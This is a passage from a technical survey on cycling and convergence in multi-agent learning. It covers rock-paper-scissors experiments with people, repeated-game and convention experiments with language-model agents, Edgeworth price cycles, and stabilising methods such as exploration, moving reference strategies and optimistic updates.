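| Paper | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 | 30 / 30 |
| Scissors | 0 / 24 | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 |

Both games have the same equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, and an average payoff of 48. In the unstable game, a loss lowers the payoff relative to a tie by much more than a win raises it. The stable game reverses this. Under replicator dynamics for a single population, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 6 ± 15.6i in the unstable game and −6 ± 15.6i in the stable one. Play should therefore rotate equally fast in both games, spiralling outwards in the unstable game and inwards in the stable one. A third game was the same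 as the unstable one except that it reversed which move beats which, so its cycles should run in the opposite direction. The players saw the moves labelled only as A, B and C.

Cason and colleagues also varied how players could move. In the slow version, a player's mixture took ten seconds to travel from one corner of the triangle to another, and in the instant version it changed immediately. In two further versions, everyone moved simultaneously in 20 rounds of nine seconds, choosing either mixtures or single actions. To measure rotation, they drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. Their index is 1 if every crossing is counter-clockwise, −1 if every crossing is clockwise, and 0 if there are equal numbers of crossings in each direction.

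| How players moved | Rotation, stable game | Rotation, unstable game | Squared distance, stable game | Squared distance, unstable game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Instantly | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| In rounds, mixtures | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| In rounds, single actions | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.093 | 0.129 |

The last two columns give the average squared distance from equilibrium, which measures the cycle's width. In the reversed game, which people played only in the slow version, the index was −0.94. This is the best evidence in the experiment, because the learning dynamics correctly predict the direction of play in all three games, whereas the Nash equilibrium is the same in all three and gives no reason for play to turn. A typical slow period contained ten or eleven laps in the unstable games, so a lap took about 17 seconds. The frequency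 did not differ significantly between the stable and unstable games, which fits the eigenvalues.

The width of the cycles helps distinguish between learning rules. In the unstable games, replicator dynamics would carry play to the edges of the triangle, while best-response dynamics would settle on a triangular limit cycle with a squared distance of 0.187. All the observed cycles were significantly narrower than that, as expected if people respond to payoffs with some exploration. Cason and colleagues calculate that exploration removes the cycle through a Hopf bifurcation when T rises above about 5.6 points.

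Play did not settle in the stable game, although the theory predicted it would. The cycles shrank from period to period but levelled off about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps too large for the smooth theory to hold. Noise may also have kept the cycles going, as in the earlier example of noisy Q-learning, and it certainly inflates the values in the bottom row of the table. If eight people each drew a single action from the equilibrium mixture, without reacting to anything, their average squared distance would be 0.078. The observed value in the stable game was 0.093, which is only slightly higher.

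### Predicting the average

When play cycles, its average over time may differ from the Nash equilibrium. For the unstable game, the average along the best-response cycle is 24.2% rock, 31.0% paper and 44.9% scissors. Economists call this average the TASP ("time average of the Shapley polygon"). It is an alternative to the Nash equilibrium prediction and is just as precise.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
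|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Average along the cycle | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Unstable game, slow | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, instant | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |
| Unstable game, rounds, mixtures | 22.5% | 34.2% | 43.3% | 49.7 |
| Unstable game, rounds, single actions | 20.5% | 33.7% | 45.8% | 50.7 |
| Stable game, rounds, single actions | 24.7% | 32.0% | 43.3% | 47.6 |

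Average play was closer to the cycle average in four of the five tests in unstable games, counting the reversed game. The exception was the slow version of the first unstable game, which had the most regular cycles. The stable game in the bottom row is another reason for caution. It has no such cycle, and play in rounds of single actions showed no consistent rotation, yet average play was still almost equal to the cycle average of the other game. Something besides cycling must be able to shift play in that direction.

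Payoffs are better evidence. In all four versions, they were significantly higher in the unstable game than in the stable one, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no difference. In the unstable game, a tie pays more than the equilibrium average, so players gain when the whole group bunches on one action. Independent random choices would not produce this gain, because each player plays only against the others. The group has to move together, as it does on a cycle. The size of the gain is less impressive. Cason and colleagues write that payoffs were closer to 51.1 than to 48 in four of five cases, but by their own figures this was true in only three.

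Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) also found a slight advantage over Nash in their earlier experiment, *Testing the TASP*. People played in random pairs and had a fourth action that was never a best reply. The advantage appeared in the most favourable condition, with high stakes and an unstable game, and the paper reported no cycles.

### Six people who see only their last opponent

Players had far less information in Wang, Xu and Zhou's *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014). The experiment divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, the computer paired group members at random, and afterwards each player saw only the pair's two actions and their own payoff. The payoff was 1 for a tie, 0 for a loss and between 1.1 and 100 for a win, depending on the group. In every group, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the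 time. Learning theory predicts that this equilibrium is unstable when the payoff for a win is below 2 and stable when it is above 2.

One group hardly changed its actions and was excluded from the analysis. In the other 59, players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which looks like equilibrium play. But the groups rotated from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to scissors and back to rock. The net rotation was in this direction in 48 of the 59 groups.

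| Payoff for a win | Equilibrium under learning | Laps per 100 rounds, observed | Laps per 100 rounds, from the response rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | unstable | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | neutral | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | stable | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 | stable | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | stable | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The last column comes from a rule in which a player looks only at whether the last round was a win, a tie or a loss, then stays or shifts with probabilities that Wang and colleagues estimated from the data. Winners mostly stayed. When a win was worth 2 or more, losers most often moved to the action that would have beaten their opponent.

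This makes a group rotate. If rock is slightly too common, paper players win more often than usual and mostly stay, while scissors players lose more often and leave, so the group drifts towards paper. Losers don't have to shift in a particular direction, as long as they stay less often than winners. At payoffs of 2 and above, individual players showed almost no preferred direction. The cycle appeared only in the group as a whole, so an analyst who tracked players one at a time would have missed it.

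The rotation rules out independent equilibrium play, which would rotate equally often in both directions. But it doesn't refute the prediction of stability, because noise also keeps a stable spiral rotating in one direction, and six players produce plenty of noise. Testing stability requires comparing the widths of the cycles, as Cason and colleagues did.

The two experiments seem to disagree about play in rounds, where Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) attributes this to two mathematical mistakes in their counting method and finds significant cycles after correcting them. The length of the record also matters, because a period of 20 rounds covers only about half a lap if a lap takes 32 to 56 rounds, as in Wang and colleagues' groups.

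### Learning or habit?

Players who respond only to the last round can produce a cycle without learning much. The 2019 review *The Rock--Paper--Scissors Game* calls the response model "phenomenological" because the model does not specify how learning changes the response probabilities.

Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, had people play against a computer that used the equilibrium mix of actions. Every action does equally well against such an opponent, so the players had nothing to learn. They still switched more after a loss or a draw than after a win, and after losing they tended to go from rock to scissors. Losers in Wang and colleagues' groups tended to switch in the same direction, so at least part of that response looks like a habit people brought to the game.

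Another part does respond to payoffs. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites an experiment in which people changed how often they repeated a winning action when the reward changed, but not how often they switched after losing. The distinction may not matter for forecasting the next few hundred rounds, but it does matter if someone changes the payoffs to try to stop a cycle, because a habit may not respond.

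### Language models that alternate

The question of whether the players are learning at all is harder to avoid with language models. Their weights stay fixed during these experiments, so a model can learn only within the conversation, by changing its choices in response to the record of earlier rounds. If it would respond in much the same way whatever the payoffs, it is following a fixed habit rather than learning.

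*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) tested four small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a game with two actions, and the prompt showed the payoffs and all earlier rounds. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony, in which the first action is better for each agent whatever the other does. The experiment covered 19,200 pairs across games, models and framings, and half of the pairs could exchange a one-sentence message before each round.

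Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched action at every one of the nine opportunities. Random choice can't explain this, because an agent that chooses at random, independently each time, switches at most half the time on average. The games don't explain it either, since learning should settle quickly in Harmony, yet both agents alternated throughout in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs. In nearly three quarters of those pairs, the agents switched in step between the best joint outcome, worth 5 points each, and the worst, worth 0.

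Qwen's overall switching rate was at least 85% in all four games, although the incentives ranged from conflict to complete agreement. A cycle of the kind the theory describes would depend on the payoffs. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat one's last answer would produce the same pattern, and that their design can't separate this from strategic instability. Ten rounds are also too few to distinguish a lasting cycle from a transient.

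Messages made play much steadier. Averaged over all conditions, the rate of switching fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and average payoffs rose in every game. Most of the drop in switching came from Qwen and Granite, whose rates fell by 83 and 74 percentage points. Gemma's rate fell by only 15 points and Falcon's by 8, and messages made these two models' play less steady in five social or team settings.

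To test whether the agents had reached an understanding, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded prompts with the latest message changed. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points compared with no message, but an unrelated sentence also reduced it by 7. Some of the immediate effect therefore came from having any extra text in the prompt.

### Conventions, group size and networks

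Language models come closer to the theory when they have to agree on a word. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), randomly paired agents each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. This allows only 1,365 possible memories, so the experimenters could record a model's response to each one and use those responses to simulate populations of any size. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. In the cases they checked, the simulations agreed closely with runs of the actual models.

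Once the researchers had written down the response rule, they could apply the eigenvalue test to a language model. Consensus on either word is a fixed point, and often both fixed points are stable. For example, when GPT-4o chooses between "White" and "African", the largest eigenvalues at the two points are −0.62 and −0.92, so both are stable. As the population size increased, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 100%.

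Bistability explains this. All agents begin with an empty memory, so every run starts from the same point, which lies in the basin of "African". In a small group, a few chance choices can carry play across the basin's boundary, but in a large group they average out. Testing only a handful of agents would therefore suggest that the outcome is random, even though it is certain in a large group.

The test also found a case where play does not settle. For Llama choosing between "less" and "more", both eigenvalues are positive, and large simulated populations never reached consensus. Flint and colleagues left it to later work to determine what such populations do instead.

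Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks and let neighbours try to agree on one of ten letters. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten encounters. The study had 432 runs of up to 1,600 encounters each.

| Network | Memory | Encounters until play settled | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
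| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in the decentralised networks and sped it up in the centralised ones, where agents formed tighter clusters. A network counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped changing. In the centralised networks, clusters often kept different letters, so most encounters succeeded even though the population remained divided.

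Every agent in all eight networks had exactly three neighbours, so each network had a spectral radius of 3. Convergence conditions based on the spectral radius therefore don't distinguish between them, although the networks behaved very differently. The conditions also don't predict how several conventions will share a network, which depends partly on clustering.

The agents did react to the record of play. Fictitious play, in which an agent replies to what its partners have done recently, predicted their choices better than a rule that repeats whatever has worked. This may be partly because each agent had instructions to analyse its history and pick the letter most likely to succeed next, which is close to a description of fictitious play.

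### Twenty agents and two attractors

Qian (2026) fixed the predictions and decision rules for an experiment before running it, and published the results that July in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*. Twenty agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose one of 16 positions. A reward rose towards a peak at position 12, a separate bonus was available only at position 0, and agents earned a little extra for standing with their neighbours. Qian tested nine combinations of reward and bonus, running each eight times.

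The agents concentrated in all 72 runs, whereas the theory under test predicted that they would stay spread out and that their average position would shift gradually as the incentives changed. When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all twenty agents stood at position 0 in every measured round. When the peak reward was much larger than the bonus, they gathered at or near the peak.

Closer to the boundary, runs under identical conditions ended in different places. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the peak and one ended almost exactly at position 0. The average position of all eight runs was 10.6, which describes neither outcome well.

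This looks like bistability, but each run lasted only 18 rounds, so the run that ended differently may still have been moving toward the other position. The agents also read the payoffs in their prompt, so they had to work out where the others would go but didn't have to learn which positions were good. An earlier attempt with a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no attractors, because its agents stayed scattered almost evenly whatever the incentives.

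Qian also reports an exploratory comparison at the same combination, in which raising the bonus by 0.5 changed nothing, whereas lowering the reward setting by 0.5 moved all eight runs to position 0. However, the two changes are not the same size, because the reward setting is the slope of the reward and lowering it by 0.5 cuts the peak by 6 points. The comparison supports the existence of a threshold, but it gives no reason to think that rewards have a stronger effect than bonuses.

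### The same state in different words

A language model responds to a text description of the state of play, rather than to the state itself as agents in the theory do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested how much this difference matters in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (August 2026). Seventeen agents moved around a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told the agents to line up.

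One description summarised the other agents' positions in six numbers. Two more were histograms that listed how many agents were in each of 24 segments, but they labelled the segments differently. For the larger of the two positive step sizes, the table shows how many of six runs ended with the agents aligned.

| Model | Six-number summary | Histogram, labelled by centres | Histogram, labelled by intervals |
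|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 6 | 6 |

So the description that aligned one model's agents kept the other's apart. This reversal is not purely a matter of wording, because the summary leaves out detail that the histograms contain. To isolate the wording, Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini the same 48 states in different forms. Its choices differed between the two histograms, which contain identical information, and between a table and a sentence giving the same six numbers. Nobody has yet shown that wording alone can switch a whole population between alignment and disorder.

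These agents had no memory, so the experiment involves no learning. Each model has a fixed response to each text, and the collective pattern follows from those responses, as it does in Flint and colleagues' simulations. The equations for a group of language models therefore have to include the prompt format, because changing how the software reports the state changes the dynamics, even if the game and the model stay the same.

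### Price cycles

Markets with competing sellers are a natural place to look for cycles outside the laboratory. A cycle can arise, for example, when two programs sell the same good to 100 customers, each willing to pay up to 10. Each seller can serve 60 customers and has no costs. Buyers go to the cheaper seller first, so the more expensive one gets the remaining 40. The programs take turns, and each sets the whole-number price that earns the most against the other's current price.

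1. If the rival charges 10, undercutting to 9 earns 9 × 60 = 540. This beats matching, which earns 500.
2. The rival replies with 8, which earns 480, and the first program then goes to 7, which earns 420.
3. Against a price of 7, undercutting to 6 would earn only 360. It is better to give up the price war and charge the leftover customers 10 each, which earns 400.
4. The next program undercuts to 9, and the cycle repeats.

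Economists call this sawtooth an Edgeworth cycle. The programs in the example apply a fixed rule to the latest price rather than learning, and people who followed the same rule by hand would produce the same prices. In the preference graph, the sawtooth is a four-step cycle between two pairs of prices, and Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that no such cycle attracts smooth learners. The cycle persists here because each seller responds only to its rival's last move.

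A sawtooth in a real price record could therefore have several causes. The sellers may be learning, or their software may be programmed to raise the price whenever it gets too low. Costs or demand may follow a weekly rhythm. One seller may also raise its price to invite the other to follow. This last cause matters to a competition authority because it would be a step towards collusion.

The example suggests ways to tell these causes apart. If price changes are very small, prices stop falling at about 6.7 (10 × 40/60), where undercutting earns no more than selling to the leftover customers at the top price. Raising each seller's capacity to 80 should lower that point to 2.5, but would have no effect on a fixed instruction to reset at a certain price. Doubling the time between updates should double the length of the cycle if the sellers are responding to each other, but a cycle caused by weekly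 changes in demand would stay weekly. The most direct test is to hold one seller's price constant for a while, which stops a cycle of mutual undercutting at once but not a cycle caused by changing costs.

A cycle that passes all these tests could still come from a fixed reaction rule. Showing that the software learns would require evidence that its rule changes with experience. That evidence could come, for example, from the software's internal estimates or from comparing its responses to the same rival price at different times.

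### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| People in continuous time | direction and width of a cycle in a known game | whether people cycle as clearly without a display of current payoffs |
| People in rounds | net rotation hidden in noisy play | whether the cycle would survive without the noise |
| Stored responses of a language model | eigenvalues, basins and very long runs | effects of anything missing from the stored prompts |
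| Live language models | effects of messages, memory and wording | long-run behaviour, if runs last only 10 to 100 rounds |
| Price records | that prices cycle when real money is at stake | what the sellers were responding to, unless someone intervenes |

None of the experiments with people or language models contains a clear case of quasi-periodic play, and most could not have produced one. In Cason and colleagues' games, the state is a single average mixture that moves in a triangle, and smooth dynamics in two dimensions cannot produce motion on a torus. The records are also short, with about ten laps per period in Cason and colleagues' games and between five and nine laps for each of Wang and colleagues' groups. The earlier example of a series with two rhythms needed about 41 laps before it stopped looking periodic.

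A suitable experiment would use two separate groups, one choosing the rows of a zero-sum game and the other the columns, which gives a four-dimensional state. At 17 seconds a lap, 41 laps would take under twelve minutes. The experiment might still not find tori, because exploration destroys them in zero-sum games, and the narrow cycles in the unstable games suggest that people explore.

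## Deciding whether to stabilise learning, and how

When agents cycle, their behaviour averages out to the equilibrium in some games, and in others the cycle gives them higher payoffs than the equilibrium would. An analyst should check for both before trying to stop the cycling.

### When the average is good enough

A cycle needs no stabilising if only long-run frequencies matter and average play reaches equilibrium. This happens in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, as shown earlier. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to zero-sum networks whose payoffs change in response to play. In one example, a population plays rock-paper-scissors while the payoffs of rarely used actions rise. Treating the environment as an additional agent turns the changing game into a larger fixed one. Play never settles, but the average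 strategies and payoffs approach the equilibrium values of the time-averaged game. An efficient algorithm can calculate these values in advance.

Biggar and Papadimitriou point out that average play also reaches a Nash equilibrium on every four-step cycle that play can follow for ever. As in matching pennies, this happens because each agent's lead stays bounded, so the opponent's average mixture must leave that agent indifferent between its two actions.

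On longer cycles the leads usually grow from lap to lap, so this argument fails. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Krishna and Sjöström, 1995) proves that in almost all two-player games, fictitious play can't converge along a cycle to an equilibrium in which each player uses more than two actions. The proof uses a matrix that turns the lengths of one lap's visits into those of the next. Its non-zero eigenvalues multiply to 1, so unless they all have size 1, at least one is larger. The visits then lengthen exponentially, which keeps the average moving.

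The result holds for "almost all" games, and zero-sum games are among the exceptions. In rock-paper-scissors, two agents can cycle through more than four profiles while their averages still converge, but in Shapley's game the averages can't converge during such a cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou extend the result to games with more than two players, including Jordan's game.

### When the cycle pays more than the equilibrium

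Learning agents can earn more when their average play misses the equilibrium than they would at the equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, studies an uneven version of Jordan's game in which each of three agents tries to differ from the previous one. An agent earns M for showing tails when the previous agent shows heads, 1 for showing heads when the previous agent shows tails, and nothing for a match. At the only equilibrium, every agent shows heads with probability 1/(M + 1), and together they earn 3M/(M + 1). Under replicator dynamics, play approaches a six-step cycle in which one agent always earns M, another 1 and the third 0, for a larger total of M + 1.

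| M | Total payoff at equilibrium | Total payoff on the cycle | Each lap is longer than the last by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4 | 68 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 11 | 1,330 |

Payoffs are low at the equilibrium because the agents randomise independently. At M = 10, all three show tails at once 75% of the time, and then they earn nothing. The cycle avoids these matches, and its total payoff of M + 1 is the highest the game allows.

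*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* gives a more general condition for networks of two-player games. If the agents' average regret vanishes and their average strategies converge to an equilibrium, their average total payoff is at least the equilibrium total. If each agent had instead played its own average mixture throughout, against the others' actual play, the payoffs would add up to the equilibrium total, because payoffs on each link are linear in both mixtures. Low regret means that no agent could have gained much by switching to its average mixture, so the actual total can't be much lower. In a zero-sum game the two totals are equal.

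In the paper's simulations of 35 random games with five or seven players, the average total payoff tended to fall as the exploration rate T rose, although not in every game. Stabilising play by raising T therefore often lowers the group's total payoff.

### The case for stabilising anyway

The group's total can be high while individual agents do badly. On the cycle with M = 10, stays lengthen so quickly that by the end of a long one, the agent earning nothing has earned nothing for about 90% of the elapsed time. With M = 1, the share is still 50%. The regret theorem has the same weakness because it concerns the group's long-run total, and one agent may lose throughout.

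A little exploration can stop the laps from lengthening without ending the cycle. At M = 1 and T = 0.01, this lets the agents take turns evenly and earn about 2/3 each on average, compared with 1/2 at the equilibrium.

The agents' payoffs may also be the wrong measure. Ligett and Piliouras's *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* describes a market where sellers make no profit at any equilibrium but keep significant profits while learning, at their customers' expense.

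Volatility can be costly in itself, as in the congestion game, where swings around the right average traffic raised the total cost.

Cycling is also a problem for anyone who wants to train a strategy and then use it. If training in matching pennies happens to stop when an agent shows heads 80% of the time, an opponent who notices this can win 0.6 points per round on average. The agent could play its average strategy from training instead, but Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, note that averaging takes a lot of computation in large games.

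Averages also adapt slowly when something outside the game changes the payoffs. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) changed the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors after 3,000 steps. The average still included all the old play, and the resulting bias takes nine times as many further steps, here 27,000, to shrink to a tenth of its size. This doesn't contradict Skoulakis and colleagues, because the payoffs in the games they study change by a fixed rule that is part of the system.

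### More exploration, and what it costs

Of the remedies, exploration is guaranteed to work in the widest range of games. In zero-sum networks, Q-learning dynamics settle at any positive T. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* shows that they settle in any game with N agents if T exceeds δ(N − 1), where δ here is the most that one agent can change another's reward for a given action by switching its own action. This bound is very conservative. In Jordan's game with M = 1, it requires T > 2, although the equilibrium already attracts nearby play when T is above 1/4.

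The cost is that play settles at a QRE instead of a Nash equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies the two coincide, so an uneven version is needed to see the difference. Leonardos and colleagues use one in which the second agent's payoff is always −2 times the first's:

| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First shows heads | 2, −4 | −2, 4 |
| First shows tails | 0, 0 | 2, −4 |

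Let x and y be the two agents' probabilities of heads, and u and v their log-odds. The Q-learning dynamics are

du/dt = 6y − 4 − Tu

dv/dt = 4 − 12x − Tv

Without exploration, the resting point is the Nash equilibrium, x = 1/3 and y = 2/3. With exploration, one finds the resting point by setting both rates of change to zero and solving for x and y numerically. At that point, the eigenvalues have real part −T, so small disturbances shrink at rate T.

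| | Nash equilibrium | T = 0.1 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent shows heads | 33.3% | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| Second agent shows heads | 66.7% | 65.5% | 54.1% |
| Second agent's loss per round against a best reply | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.84 |
| Time for a disturbance to halve | never | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Rounds for a disturbance to halve, at the best learning rate | never | 500 | 6 |

Raising T tenfold makes the smooth dynamics settle ten times as fast, but moves the second agent's strategy about ten times as far from the Nash equilibrium. For an algorithm that learns in rounds, the speedup is more than eightyfold, because a low T also requires a lower learning rate. The best learning rate is about 0.003 at T = 0.1 and 0.2 at T = 1.

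The better rate depends on how the agents will use the result. At T = 1 the agents settle almost at once, and while they play each other the first agent earns 0.68 per round, close to the equilibrium value of 0.67. But if the second agent then faces a new opponent who plays a best reply, it loses half a point more per round than it would with the Nash strategy.

Leonardos and colleagues suggest lowering T slowly, so that play has time to reach the current QRE as the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium. But in games with several stable outcomes, such as the Stag Hunt, even a temporary rise in T can move play permanently to a worse outcome.

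Exploration has failed as a remedy if the swings stop only when every agent is playing almost at random. The analyst should record payoffs as well as changes in strategy, because a plot of strategies that have stopped moving looks like a success even when play is almost random.

### Moving a reference strategy

Exploration pulls each agent towards an even mixture, but regularisation can instead pull it towards any chosen reference strategy. In the equations above, this replaces −Tu with −T(u − m), where m is the log-odds of heads in the first agent's reference strategy. The second agent's equation changes in the same way.

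Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, change the agents' rewards in this way and build algorithms that converge exactly to a Nash equilibrium. In the version that Zhang and Stella describe, the agents settle, the point they reach becomes the new reference, and they settle again. The pull toward the reference vanishes when the agents are at it, so they can settle at the same interior point again only if the payoffs alone keep them there.

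In the uneven game at T = 1, starting from an even reference, the settled strategies are:

| Stage | First agent shows heads | Second agent shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 32.0% | 68.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Each stage roughly halves the remaining distance to Nash, and after six stages both probabilities are within about 0.2 percentage points of it. At the best learning rate, each stage takes about 40 rounds to shrink a disturbance to 1% of its size, so six stages take about 240. With T fixed at 0.1, the same reduction takes about 3,300 rounds, and the second agent still ends up 1.2 points from Nash. The moving reference is faster and more accurate in this game.

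The guarantees cover monotone games, such as zero-sum networks, in which the rewards shift, on balance, against any joint change of strategy. The remedy can also work in other games, but only with a suitable T. In Jordan's game with M = 1, an eigenvalue calculation near the equilibrium gives a suitable range of 1/4 to 1/2. Play doesn't settle within a stage if T is smaller, and if T is larger, it settles but each new reference is further from the equilibrium than the last.

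Using a moving reference requires choosing both how strongly to pull strategies towards it and when to move it. Zhang and Stella argue that this becomes hard when the payoffs are unknown or changing. When they changed the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors continuously, replicator dynamics with a moving reference oscillated widely around the shifting equilibrium. Logging the reference strategies helps detect failure. Their successive moves should get smaller, and if they don't, the stages are too short, the pull has the wrong strength or the game is changing.

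### Optimistic updates

An optimistic agent tries to anticipate the next payoff. In place of the latest payoff r(t), it uses 2r(t) − r(t − 1), which assumes that the most recent change will continue. Multiplicative weights in matching pennies then becomes, near the equilibrium,

u(t + 1) = u(t) + h[2v(t) − v(t − 1)]

v(t + 1) = v(t) − h[2u(t) − u(t − 1)]

Each round of optimistic updates multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2, which is less than 1 for any positive step size h up to 1/2. At h = 0.1, the distance halves in about 137 rounds, whereas with ordinary updates it doubles in about 139. Optimistic updates therefore turn the outward spiral into an inward one at about the same speed, while taking turns only stops the spiral from widening. Optimistic updates also leave the equilibrium where it is, so play approaches the Nash equilibrium itself.

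In October 2026, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that this works in harmonic games, which extend far beyond two-player zero-sum games. A game is harmonic if, at every combination of actions, the gains and losses from all possible switches by single agents add up to zero when each switch is given a suitable positive weight. Two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, including the uneven game above, are harmonic. Harmonic games can also have many players, payoffs whose total varies, and several equilibria.

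If the step size is constant and small enough, and a mild extra condition holds, the agents' actual strategies approach an equilibrium exponentially fast. The exponent is proportional to the square of the step size, as in matching pennies. If there are several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the agents reach. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove that ordinary updates move strategies away from equilibrium in harmonic games made up of networks of two-player games.

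Jordan's game isn't harmonic, because when all three agents show heads, each gains by switching, and no positive weights can make three gains add up to zero. Its equilibrium repels play even in continuous time, and with small steps, anticipation is too weak to overcome this.

Noise also limits optimistic updates. Zhang and Stella note that the guarantees usually assume exact payoffs and that performance gets worse without them. If the agents in matching pennies see only each other's coins, a rough linear estimate gives their log-odds a lasting standard deviation of about 2. One standard deviation either side of even odds covers probabilities of heads from 12% to 88%. A smaller step doesn't help, because it weakens the damping as much as the noise. Swings that stay equally wide at a lower learning rate therefore suggest that optimistic updates have failed. With exploration, a lower learning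 rate does narrow the swings.

### How much the agents observe

Recent results on final strategies differ mainly in what they assume the agents can see. *The Harder Path* (April 2026) proves that when agents in two-player zero-sum games see only their own payoffs, their final strategies can't, in general, approach equilibrium faster than t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds, although their average strategies can reach t^(−1/2). At these rates, cutting the error to a hundredth takes 10,000 times as many rounds for average strategies and 100 million times as many for final strategies. In some games, as one agent gets closer to its equilibrium mixture, the payoffs of its opponent's actions become more similar, which gives the opponent less to learn from.

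Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* that the disadvantage disappears if agents can also see their opponent's actions. Their algorithm estimates the payoffs of the whole game, solves a regularised version of the estimate and changes strategy only occasionally. Where possible, letting agents observe one another's actions may help more than a better learning rule.

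| What each agent sees | Games covered | How the error of the final strategy shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payoffs of all its actions | harmonic | exponentially (Lazarsfeld and colleagues) |
| Its own payoff and the opponent's action | two-player zero-sum | as t^(−1/2) (Hait and colleagues) |
| Only its own payoff | two-player zero-sum | no faster than t^(−1/4) (*The Harder Path*) |

Even in two-player zero-sum games with exact payoffs, the best attainable convergence rate is not fully understood, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

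Agents can also turn a convergent average into a convergent final strategy. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes and extends a method from 2025 in which a learning algorithm runs in the background. For a phase of many rounds, each agent plays close to the running average of the algorithm's suggestions. The agent uses those rounds to estimate what its actions earn, then passes the estimates to the algorithm. The strategies the agents play settle even if the algorithm's suggestions keep changing. The method works for two-player zero-sum games, but learning is slow because each phase provides only one update.

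### Rules that settle without regularisation

Some learning rules converge in zero-sum games without exploration. Under Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, only actions that earn more than the agent's average attract probability:

dxᵢ/dt = [rᵢ − r̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [rⱼ − r̄]₊

Here [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In matching pennies, the first agent moves towards heads at speed 2(1 − x)²(2y − 1) when y is above one half, and towards tails at speed 2x²(1 − 2y) when y is below it. An agent that favours heads therefore moves slowly towards heads and quickly towards tails, which removes the overshoot. The Smith rule, under which agents switch between actions at rates that depend on the payoff difference, also converges in zero-sum games.

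These rules settle at the Nash equilibrium, but slowly. Near the centre of matching pennies, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equations have the same Jacobian as the replicator equations, so only the nonlinear terms damp the motion. If r is the distance from the centre, 1/r grows by about 1.7 per unit of time. Halving the distance therefore takes roughly one lap around the centre when r is 0.1, but nine laps when r is 0.01. With exploration, every halving takes the same time.

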